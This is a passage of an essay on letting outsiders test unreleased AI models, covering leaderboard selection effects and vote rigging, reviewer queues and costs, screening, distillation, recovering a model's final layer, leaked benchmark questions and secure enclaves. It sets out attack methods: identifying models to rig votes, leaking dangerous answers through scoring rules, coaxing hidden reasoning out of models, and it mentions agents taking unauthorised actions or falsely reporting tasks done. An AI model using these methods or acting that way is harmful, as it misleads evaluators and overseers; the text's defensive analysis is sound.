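Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error. The margins were about 20 points each, so a gap of 17 or more would arise by chance roughly one time in four. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that picks the highest of several scores is exploiting such chance differences.

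Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. In one passage, the audit's simulated gain was about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in another it was about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. Its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table and far below 100.

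Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. If a developer tests 27 versions and releases the one people like best, users get a better-liked model. According to the note, helping developers do this is part of a benchmark's job. The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If luck has added 13 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes, about half of that remains after 3,000 more.

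Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides had interests at stake. Several of the auditors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. Arena has since built a business selling evaluations to developers, with annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

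Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought that Arena's first public replies avoided the question of developers picking their best score. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. This seems the most useful remedy, because readers could then judge for themselves how much luck had raised a model's score.

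The audit also argued that developers learn from the prompts. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. The auditors trained one model without Arena data and another on 70% Arena data. On a test made from Arena prompts, the first model had a win rate of 23.5% against a standard opponent, and the second had 49.9%. The second model scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. Arena objected that an AI model, not people, had judged the first test. The experiment therefore makes some gain on the live site likely, but it doesn't prove that the gain would be as large.

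Arena changed several rules afterwards. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of models first run under a code name as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models, after the auditors complained that 205 had quietly stopped appearing. But Arena did not adopt the auditors' main proposals to publish every variant's score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The April 2026 rules still allow several variants and state no maximum.

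A developer with its own server could eliminate the selection problem by discarding the votes it used to choose the variant and publishing a score based only on new votes. Arena has shown that discarding old votes is practical. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

### Rigging the vote

Blind voting works only while voters can't tell which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers who worked with Arena's developers, shows that models are easy to identify. Asking "Who are you?" identified the model family more than 90% of the time. Arena throws out votes when an answer names the model, so the researchers also trained simple software to recognise models by the words they use. With well-chosen prompts, the software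 was right more than 95% of the time.

They then simulated an attacker who votes for one model whenever it appears. Moving the second-place model to first took about 700 votes, and moving the fifth-place model to first took about 3,100. The attacker had to submit 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second, because the chosen model was usually not in the battle.

Min and colleagues found a more efficient method. All the scores depend on one another, so an attacker can use every battle, even those that don't include the model they want to promote. In the example with models A, B and C, someone who wants B to overtake A can vote for C whenever C meets A. In a simulation that started from real voting records, this method raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places, while about 27,000 honest votes raised it by one. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve some models'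 positions.

These were simulations, and as of early 2025 Arena knew of no real attempt. By then the site limited how fast people could vote, tried to detect automated visitors, and was adding logins. In September 2025 it started removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Outsiders would find it harder to promote an unreleased model, because they would need many of its outputs to train the recognition software. The developer has those outputs, so an operator should bar the developer's employees from voting and look for votes from the developer's network.

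A ranking can depend on a few votes even if nobody has manipulated it. Huang and colleagues found that deleting 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top model in one Arena data set by reversing only 3 of 57,477 votes. Both teams searched for the votes that mattered most, but changing the same number at random had hardly any effect on the overall order. The top two models were probably almost tied, so it is sensible to report them as tied.

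### What a vote measures

Suppose the linguist's story appears in a battle. Model A answers "David". Model B writes three well-organised paragraphs, with the names in bold, and concludes that Carla has the key. A visitor who doesn't work through the story may well vote for B. The vote accurately records the visitor's preference, but B's answer is wrong. If both models had said "Carla", the visitor could still have picked a winner, because a battle compares the two answers without checking whether either is correct.

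*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But it covered models from 2023 and early 2024, whose mistakes were easier to spot. Few visitors could now tell which of two long mathematical proofs contains an error, and many people ask a question because they don't know the answer.

Votes also depend on things unrelated to the answers. In 2026 Arena started turning some ordinary chats into battles and found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, so it corrected the scores for this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters have also become more demanding over time. If so, a model that hasn't changed could win less approval each year.

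Arena has tried to measure more than general popularity. Since November 2025 it has had a separate ranking based on the most expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. In March 2026 it restricted votes on videos to the person who wrote the prompt, who knows best what the video was supposed to show. It now ranks AI agents partly by what they do, and in October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

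A vote is the right way to judge the story about the nervous dragon, because the developer wants to know what people prefer. The operator should score the story about the key with the linguist's rule instead and ignore the votes. Some prompts need both kinds of judgment. If a prompt asks for an explanation of a medical test result, readers can judge whether the explanation is clear, but a doctor has to judge whether it is right. The operator could ask visitors only about clarity and send a random selection of the answers to doctors who don't see the votes.

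## Working out how many prompts the scheme can handle

A developer that promises the public 20 prompts a day should first check that it can keep the promise. Somebody has to screen each prompt, the developer's computers have to run it, and somebody has to read the outputs, either to hold back dangerous ones or to score them. The slowest of these three stages limits how many prompts the scheme can handle. If reviewers can get through only 100 prompts a day, the scheme can't handle more than that, even if the developer adds computers.

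### How long a prompt waits for a reviewer

Suppose one reviewer needs 4 minutes per prompt on average, so she can clear 15 an hour. If prompts arrive at 12.5 an hour, or 100 in an eight-hour day, she is busy five-sixths of the time and seems to have some slack. But three prompts may arrive within a minute, and one of them may take a quarter of an hour because it is in Finnish. In the simplest model of such a queue, both the arrivals and the review times vary at random, and the mean time from arrival to decision is

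W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of prompts that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can clear. With 12.5 arrivals, W is 1/2.5 hours, or 24 minutes, and the review itself takes only 4 of them.

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer busy | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of prompts in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 8 minutes | 1 |
| 12.5 | 83% | 24 minutes | 5 |
| 14.5 | 97% | 2 hours | 29 |
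| 14.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 149 |
| 15 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The times rise so steeply because the reviewer can clear a cluster of prompts only with her spare capacity. At 12.5 arrivals an hour she can clear 2.5 more than come in, but at 14.5 she can clear only 0.5 more, so prompts take five times as long. Even at exactly 15 the backlog keeps growing, because she can't make up the time lost when her inbox was empty.

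These are long-run averages, and near full capacity the queue takes weeks to reach them. A developer that tries out its scheme for two days at 14.5 prompts an hour will see much shorter waits than its users will get later.

The last column of the table comes from Little's law. In any queue that isn't growing or shrinking over time, the average number of items present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays:

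L = λW

The law holds no matter how irregular the arrivals and review times are, so an outsider can use it without knowing anything about the reviewers. If a scheme completes 100 prompts a day and has 300 waiting, the linguist can expect an answer in about three days. The developer can also use the law to decide when to stop accepting prompts. One reviewer clears 240 prompts in two working days, so a developer that promises a decision within that time should close the form when 240 are waiting.

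At four minutes each, a thousand prompts take about 67 hours to review, so the developer needs at least nine reviewers to finish them in an eight-hour day. Those nine would have to read for 93% of the day, which few people could keep up. If each reviewer reads for six hours, the developer needs twelve.

The reviewers should share one inbox. With nine reviewers and 125 prompts arriving an hour, the same kind of queue gives a mean time of just under 9 minutes. If each reviewer had her own inbox with a ninth of the prompts, the mean would be 54 minutes, because one reviewer could have a long backlog while another had nothing to do.

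### What the computing costs

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word and averages about three-quarters of an English word. If the developer draws ten samples of 2,000 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts, the model writes 20 million tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, the 20 million tokens of output cost $800, and the prompts add about $8 if they average 100 tokens. Small models are far cheaper. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million tokens of output. Both companies halve their prices for batches that can wait up to a day.

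| Model | Output price per million tokens | 20 million tokens at once | 20 million tokens in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $800 | $400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $400 | $200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $200 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $10 | $5 |

Reviewers paid $50 an hour cost about $3,300 to screen the same 1,000 prompts. With short prompts and answers of moderate length, reviewers therefore cost more than computing, even for the most expensive models.

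Nobody outside the company knows what an unreleased model costs to run. It may cost more than the public price of a similar model, because it may be larger and slower than anything on sale, or less, because public prices normally include some profit. If the developer's machines are already full, though, outsiders' prompts displace paying customers, so the public price of a similar model is a fair measure of what the scheme costs.

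Output length is the least certain assumption in this estimate. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering, and the reasoning counts as output. When Willison had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at maximum effort, or roughly 2,900 and 22,000 tokens. Ten thousand samples at maximum effort would cost nearly $8,900. The submitter and the operator should therefore agree on the effort setting and on a maximum length for each output.

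Long prompts can also be expensive. If each prompt includes a 100,000-token report, the input alone costs 80 cents per sample at Fable 5.2's price, or $8,000 for 10,000 samples. When all the prompts share the same report, the software can keep the processed text in a cache and reuse it for $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. This doesn't always work in a batch, because requests run at the same time and in any order. Anthropic's *Batch processing* reports that the shared text is typically in the cache for 30% to 98% of requests.

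### What the public batch services allow

OpenAI and Anthropic sell batch processing for their public models, and the limits on those services give an idea of how many prompts are routine. The figures below come from Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Batch API*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests in one batch | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Largest file | 200 MB | 256 MB |
| Turnaround | Within 24 hours, often sooner | Usually under 1 hour, at most 24 |
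| Discount | 50% | 50% |
| Other limits | 2,000 new batches an hour, and a cap on waiting prompt tokens for each model | A cap on the number of requests waiting |
| Results available for | 30 days unless the user chooses less | 29 days |

If each sample is a separate request, 1,000 prompts with ten samples each make 10,000 requests, which fit in one batch at either company. A million prompts with ten samples each would take 200 batches at OpenAI or 100 at Anthropic. OpenAI's limit on new batches would easily allow that, so its cap on tokens waiting to be processed would matter more.

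The outputs may come back in a different order from the requests, so the operator has to label every request, for example "template 7, row 12, sample 3". Otherwise the linguist won't know which answer belongs to which story.

If a batch isn't finished after 24 hours, the service cancels the remaining requests and returns the completed ones. The missing requests may well include the hardest questions, because hard questions tend to produce long answers, and Anthropic warns that a single output of 300,000 tokens can take over an hour. The operator should therefore rerun the missing requests before anyone calculates a score.

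A third-party operator may have access only through an ordinary interface that limits requests per minute. *Prompto* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2024) describes free software from the Alan Turing Institute for this situation. The software reads a file of prompts and sends them at regular intervals without waiting for earlier answers. At 50 requests a minute, it sends one every 1.2 seconds. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 25 requests are in progress at any moment, by Little's law, and 10,000 prompts take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Waiting for each answer before sending the next prompt would take 83 hours.

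When a request fails, the software moves it to the back of the queue and tries again, up to a limit the operator sets. It can also watch a folder and run new files as they arrive, in order of their last edit, so a submitter who fixes a typo while waiting would lose her place.

### Tasks that take hours

Costs are much higher if the model works on each prompt for hours, writing programs and running them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested models on 77 long tasks carried out through a computer's command line. On average, a model took 94 minutes and made about 260 successive calls per task, at an estimated cost of $48.40, roughly 600 times the cost of one 2,000-token answer at Fable 5.2's price. A thousand such tasks would cost $48,400 with one run each and $484,000 with ten. To finish the 10,000 runs in a day, the developer would have to run about 650 at once.

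The strongest models can spend more than the average across models. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't, at a price per token a quarter higher than its successor's. Every model spent between 83% and 99% of its total on tasks it never solved.

A developer could save most of this money by stopping each run at, say, $100. But models kept making progress for hours on tasks they didn't finish, so a low limit may hide an ability that a patient user would find. The operator can at least score how far the model got and report the limit with the result, so that readers don't conclude from a failure within $100 that the model can't do the task.

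The number of runs is easier to cut. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test of how well models do AI research, ran each model three times on each task. Opus 4.7 had the highest best-of-three score, 0.790, at a mean cost of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. The cheapest model, LongCat-2.0, cost $3.90. An outside tester can't replace the unreleased model with a cheaper one, but she can try out her set-up on a cheaper model first, before the developer spends hundreds of dollars on runs that were bound to fail.

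The batch discount is hard to use for these tasks because the operator's software has to do something between calls, such as run a program. If each call took an hour in a batch, 260 calls would take about eleven days. Anthropic avoids this for its own tools, including web search and code execution, by letting the model use them repeatedly within a single batch request.

### Reading the outputs

An output of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words if all of it is text for the reader. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 6 minutes to read it. Reading the 10,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 hours, or a working day for 125 people, which is fifteen times as long as screening the prompts.

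For many tests, nobody has to read all the outputs. The linguist's scoring rule checks each of hers instantly. Chan and colleagues' software includes functions that check whether an output matches or contains an expected answer, and it can also use a second model to grade the outputs. GPT-6 Luna could read all 20 million tokens for $2, plus a little for writing its verdicts, though somebody still has to check that it grades correctly.

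Screening outputs for danger is harder to automate. If 20 of the day's prompts concern something like viruses, drawing ten samples for each produces 200 outputs, which take 20 hours to read. The developer could draw three samples per prompt instead, which would cut the reading to 6 hours. The submitter would get a much rougher estimate of how often the model succeeds, but that is better than having her prompts refused because nobody has time to read the outputs.

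### Getting more prompts through

Approving whole classes of prompts saves the most reviewer time. One reviewer can assess 20 classes in 10 hours, at 30 minutes each. If each class contains 1,000 prompts, reviewing all 20,000 individually would take about 1,330 hours. Generating ten samples of 2,000 tokens for each of the 20,000 prompts would still cost $16,000 at Fable 5.2's standard price, so computing would then limit how many prompts the scheme can handle. A reviewer's mistake also matters more, since it lets through a thousand harmful prompts instead of one.

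Classes don't help when a thousand people send a thousand unrelated questions, but the developer can have software screen every prompt and pass the doubtful ones to a person. GPT-6 Luna can check a million prompts for about $60 if the filter's instructions and the prompt total 500 tokens and the verdict takes 20. OpenAI's batch service also accepts requests to its moderation model, which flags harmful text and images.

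Suppose the filter flags 50 of the day's 1,000 prompts. A reviewer reads those and 50 more, chosen at random from the 950 that passed. That takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the scheme needs one reviewer instead of the nine it would take to read every prompt. Most submitters don't wait for a reviewer.

Such spot checks measure how good the filter is, but they stop very few harmful prompts. If one harmful prompt gets past the filter, the reviewer has about a 5% chance of picking it. If she reads 50 and finds nothing wrong, up to 6% of the prompts that passed could still be harmful (at 95% confidence). After 20 days and 1,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.3%, or about three harmful prompts a day. A developer can accept that if the worst likely output is an offensive story. If a single answer could help someone attack a power station, the developer needs a person to read every prompt on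 the subject, whether or not the filter flags it.

Software can also look for faults in the tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine tasks from six well-known benchmarks, at a mean cost of about $0.60 per task. Auditing twenty prompt classes at that price would cost $12, a small sum when one bad scoring rule can ruin thousands of runs. Auditing every prompt individually would be wasteful, since auditing 1,000 prompts would cost more than running them in a batch.

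Merging duplicates can cut the mean time by a larger proportion than it cuts the number of prompts. In the Arena data described earlier, removing exact and near copies cut the number of prompts by a fifth. The same cut would take a lone reviewer from 14.5 prompts an hour to 11.6, and the mean time would drop from 2 hours to about 18 minutes. The operator can draw one set of samples and send it to everyone who asked. But the software should merge near copies only when they come from different people, because the linguist may send five wordings of one question to compare the answers.

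The developer can also publish past prompts with all their outputs and let people search them before they submit. Someone who finds her question there gets an answer immediately without taking up a reviewer's time. Each entry needs the model version and settings, since an answer from March may be wrong about the version running in June. The developer should leave out prompts that would lose their value as tests once public.

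### Deciding whose prompts to run

If demand still exceeds capacity, the developer has to turn some prompts away, and most people would rather be refused on the first day than wait weeks for an answer. Suppose the scheme receives 500 prompts a day and can handle 100. If it accepts them all, 2,000 prompts will be waiting after a five-day week, and the last person in the queue will wait another 20 working days.

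A quota is the simplest limit, and it also makes the model harder to copy through its outputs. But a quota on prompts discourages the submissions that make the best use of the reviewer's time. A limit of ten prompts per person would rule out the linguist's file, though the file takes far less time to check than a thousand unrelated questions. A quota of 40 reviewer-minutes would let one person send ten single prompts and another send a class of a thousand. The scheme would also need a token limit, because ten samples for each prompt in that class could cost $800. The linguist's 5,000 outputs would fit easily within such a limit. If they average 200 tokens, they total a million tokens and cost $40.

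Quotas don't help when too many people want to submit. A daily lottery for the 100 places would give each of the 500 a 20% chance, and somebody who entered every day would have about a 90% chance of getting in within ten days. Nobody gains by living in a convenient time zone or by writing a script that submits at midnight. The lottery should draw whole submissions, so that a test and its controls stay together. But a lottery gives an idle question the same chance as one that could change a decision about releasing the model.

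Experts can move important prompts to the front of the queue. Suppose 14.5 prompts arrive an hour and the reviewer always takes the most urgent fifth first. Those prompts get a decision in about 9 minutes on average instead of 2 hours, while the mean for the rest rises to about 2 hours and 28 minutes. The added delay for the rest is small as long as the favoured group stays small. But if an expert spends 2 minutes judging how important each prompt is, sorting becomes another stage that can run short of capacity. Giving priority by a rule takes less time. For example, the rule could favour tests whose results the developer needs before a launch.

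The developer can combine priority with a lottery, as on a public server. For example, it can reserve 20 of the 100 daily places for urgent tests and draw the other 80 by lot.

### Ten, a thousand or a million prompts a day

The table assumes 4 minutes of screening per prompt, ten samples of 2,000 tokens, and Fable 5.2's standard price.

| Prompts a day | Screening by hand | Computing | Suitable scheme |
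|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 minutes | $8 | Relay by email |
| 1,000 | 67 hours | $800 | Web form with automatic screening, or prompt classes, run as a batch |
| 1,000,000 | 67,000 hours | $800,000 | Automatic public server, or a few very large prompt classes |

At ten prompts a day, one employee can read every prompt and answer submitters' questions. Pasting in 100 samples by hand at a minute each would take another hour and 40 minutes, so a short script is worth writing even at this volume. The employee could also easily read 100 short outputs, but not 100 long ones, which would take 10 hours.

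People can still supervise a thousand prompts a day, though that is too many for a relay. One reviewer can handle the flagged prompts and the spot checks, and the batch can run overnight for $400. If the model is dangerous enough that a person must approve everything, the developer should accept only classes of prompts at this scale, because a single class of 1,000 prompts takes half an hour to approve.

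At a million prompts a day, reading each one would take more than 8,000 reviewers. An open server therefore has to rely on its filter, and a reviewer who checks 100 prompts a day sees one in ten thousand. The developer would probably draw one sample per prompt, which still costs $80,000 a day at Fable 5.2's price, or $1,000 at GPT-6 Luna's. An open server is reasonable for a model whose worst answers do little harm. A developer with a more dangerous model can still run a million prompts a day if they come from known submitters, in 100 classes of 10,000 prompts each. At 30 minutes per class, seven reviewers could approve all 100 classes in a day.

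## Protecting the model and the submitted prompts

Running outsiders' prompts carries risks for both sides. The developer may send back something dangerous or give a competitor the material to copy its model. The submitter has to hand over her test, which may lose its value once the developer has read it.

### Keeping dangerous answers from getting out

A developer can screen prompts and outputs, delay releasing the outputs, or return scores instead of text. Each of these measures makes the results less useful to the submitter.

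Screening blocks some harmless prompts, such as the tug-of-war caption that DALL-E 2's filter rejected, and it takes reviewers' time. It can also distort the results. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and four of its ten outputs are correct. The screener withholds those four because they are dangerous. The chemist sees six failures and concludes that the model can't. To prevent this, the operator should report how many outputs it withheld and have somebody qualified score them.

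Delaying an output helps only if it will become less dangerous with time. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the developer can withhold the output until the browser's maker has fixed the flaw. But a recipe for a nerve agent will be just as dangerous next year. Delay also slows down follow-up questions, so the developer may release the model before the submitter has asked them all.

Returning scores reveals much less than returning text, but the submitter then can't check her scoring rule. Scores can still reveal a dangerous answer. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same output every time, so a malicious submitter could send one dangerous question repeatedly with a different rule each time, such as one point if the first letter comes before N. Five scores can identify a letter, so 5,000 scores, the number in the linguist's batch, could reveal a 1,000-letter answer. Reviewers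 therefore need to read the scoring rules as carefully as the prompts. The developer can also return only a total for each template.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights by sending it many prompts and training another model to produce similar outputs. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

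In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later that year the company described a larger campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba. According to ThePrint, it involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

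The table shows how long a scheme that returned 1,000 outputs a day would take to supply as many.

| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Exchanges | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 5 months |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 9 years |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 36 years |
| These three together | 16 million | 44 years |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 413 years |

The 44-year estimate assumes one output per prompt. With ten samples each, 1,000 prompts a day would yield 16 million outputs in about four and a half years, though ten answers to one question are less useful for training a copy than answers to ten questions. The daily limit must also apply to all submitters combined. If it were ten prompts per person, 24,000 fake submitters could collect 16 million outputs in 67 days, even with one output per prompt.

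Copying a narrow skill may take far fewer examples. In *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), researchers trained a small model on 1,000 worked solutions that a stronger model had written for a logic game. The small model then did much better on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A scheme with a limit of 1,000 prompts a day could supply that many in one day.

Experts disagree about how much distillation helps a developer build a leading model. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called it the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy in a joint advisory in September 2026. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that its importance is declining. He puts the usual training set at around a million prompts and says that much more training of other kinds has to follow. Sending a million prompts at 1,000 a day would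 take nearly three years, so a low limit makes it impractical to copy a whole model this way, whichever view is right.

Lambert also thinks such data would be very hard to use without the model's written reasoning. Copiers seem to agree, since OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, manipulated the company's models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by returning only final answers and refusing prompts that ask for the hidden reasoning. But safety testers often need the reasoning, because it may show that the model was treating the prompt as a possible test. The developer could give it only to a few known testers.

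Automatic defences may also block legitimate testers. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts that target one narrow ability, and the linguist's twenty templates fit that description. Her outputs are single names and would be nearly useless for training, but a detector that checks only prompts might still block her. A person who has read her file can make an exception.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Some countermeasures Anthropic announced in February were meant to make outputs less useful for training. If a developer uses such a countermeasure during a test, the operator should record it in the log because it may change the answers.

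None of this protects against a single dangerous answer, which an outsider can get as easily from a scheme that runs ten prompts a day as from one that runs a million.

### Recovering parts of a model

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, but outsiders have also recovered some of the actual weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did this to models they could reach only through a programming interface.

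Their method exploits the last step of the calculation. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. Its final layer, a table of weights W, converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The software then turns the scores into probabilities. LLaMA 7B, one of the models in the study, has 32,000 possible tokens but an h of only 4,096, so each set of 32,000 scores depends on just 4,096 numbers. An attacker who has collected 4,096 sufficiently different sets can reproduce any other set by adding multiples of them. By finding how many sets this takes, the attacker learns h, which is a clue to the model's size. The attacker can also recover W from the same data, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

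"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The attack also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo (the length of its internal vectors), and the paper estimates that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000. The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a copy with it alone.

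The attack worked on interfaces that either returned token probabilities or let users raise and lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. An operator who returns only text, generated at ordinary settings, doesn't expose the model to this attack. If a test depends on probabilities, the operator can compare them and report only which of two answers was more likely.

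### When the developer has seen the test

When a linguist emails her stories to a developer, she shows its staff what she is testing. They could train the model on her stories, or on thousands of new ones about keys and coats. The next version might then score 100% on her test and still lose track of a parcel that passes through three offices. Her stories could also end up in the training data by accident, for example if an engineer collects the data from old logs and doesn't notice that her prompts are among them.

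Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. They also cite 2026 work by Schaeffer and others, in which leaked questions raised the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

Exposing prompts can reveal some submitters' secrets as well as spoil a good test. For example, a government institute's prompts about viruses may show what its experts are worried about. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside testing protect testers' secrets especially poorly.

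### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on the problems. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support.

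In January 2025 a post on LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the comments that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake by not insisting on telling the contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions, but said there was a "verbal agreement" that it would not train on them.

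According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions to all but a held-back set of 50, which Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get only the statements for those 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems themselves.

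OpenAI said that it "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". This is plausible, if only because Epoch's paper came out six weeks before the o3 announcement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

The critics had a good point about the verbal agreement, which covered only training. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* notes that a developer can gain a lot from a test without training on it. The developer might build twenty experimental versions of a model, try them all on the problems and continue with the best. The problems would then determine which version it chose, even though none had been trained on them. OpenAI's later statement, if true, rules this out too, but outsiders had no way to check it.

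One commenter on LessWrong told Epoch to get the agreement in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that this would help, since nobody could tell whether OpenAI was keeping to it. Another reader answered that a written promise would at least be riskier to break, because an employee might reveal the breach. That seems right, and asking for one would have taken Epoch little effort.

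In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer also objected to the held-back set. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, but OpenAI was going to receive the problem statements without the solutions. It could still pay mathematicians to solve them, so the set offered only partial protection.

### Held-back questions and contracts

The linguist can hold back some of her questions more strictly than Epoch did. She writes 100 rows of names and objects, has software split them in half at random, and sends the first 50. When the developer produces a new version of the model, she sends all 100. If the new version gets 95% on the first 50 and 70% on the other 50, it has probably learned from the first 50. With so few rows, a gap between 90% and 80% could easily be chance.

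This catches a developer that trained the model on her exact stories, but not one that wrote thousands of similar stories to train on, because the model would then do well on both halves. So she also needs to hold back a few templates that test the same ability in a different way, such as one about parcels and offices. Held-back questions work only once, because the developer sees them when it runs them.

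A contract can cover uses that held-back questions can't detect. It should allow the developer to use the prompts only for the agreed test, and specifically forbid training on them, using them to choose between model versions, and writing similar questions. It should also name the employees who may read them and set a date for deleting the prompts and outputs, including backups. The developer may want to keep its records in case somebody disputes the results, but it can delete the text if the submitter keeps the full log and both sides keep a cryptographic hash of it.

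### Publishing a fingerprint beforehand

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. The linguist could use it like this:

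1. She finishes her file of prompts, expected answers and scoring rules.
2. She adds a long random string to the end. Without it, someone who guessed her wording could calculate the code for the guess and see that it matched.
3. She calculates the code and posts it somewhere public that records the date.
4. She sends the prompts to the operator and gets the results.
5. When she no longer needs to keep the test secret, she publishes the complete file, including the random string. Anybody can recalculate the code and compare.

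A match proves she wrote the questions and scoring rules before the date of the post and did not adjust them to suit the results. It doesn't prove she reported all her tests. She could post codes for ten files and reveal only the one that made the model look worst, so readers should ask what happened to the other nine. If she wants to publish some prompts and keep others for later, she can give each prompt its own random string and code.

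A fingerprint doesn't stop the developer from reading the prompts or training on them. But the developer can also publish a fingerprint of the model's weights before the prompts arrive. If the model then answers the prompts using the same weights, the developer can't have trained it on those prompts in between. Outsiders still need a way to confirm which weights the operator ran.

### Secure hardware

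Both sides could give their material to someone they trust. *TRUCE* (2024) describes an arrangement in which a third party receives the model and the test, runs one on the other and keeps both secret. Few developers would hand over the weights of their best model on those terms. The alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Trask and colleagues explain how it works:

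1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. One side rents a computer with such a chip and starts the agreed software. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the computer off.
3. As the software loads, the chip calculates fingerprints of it and signs them. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved.
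4. Each side then sends its own material in encrypted form. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a new key that never leaves the hardware.
5. The software runs the test, sends the results to whoever should receive them, and shuts down. The chip destroys the key.

Google's 2026 pilot was the first to use this method with one organisation's secret model and another's secret test. The tester, AVERI, drew its prompts from AILuminate, the industry group MLCommons' collection of prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and other topics. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs themselves, so Google didn't see the answers either.

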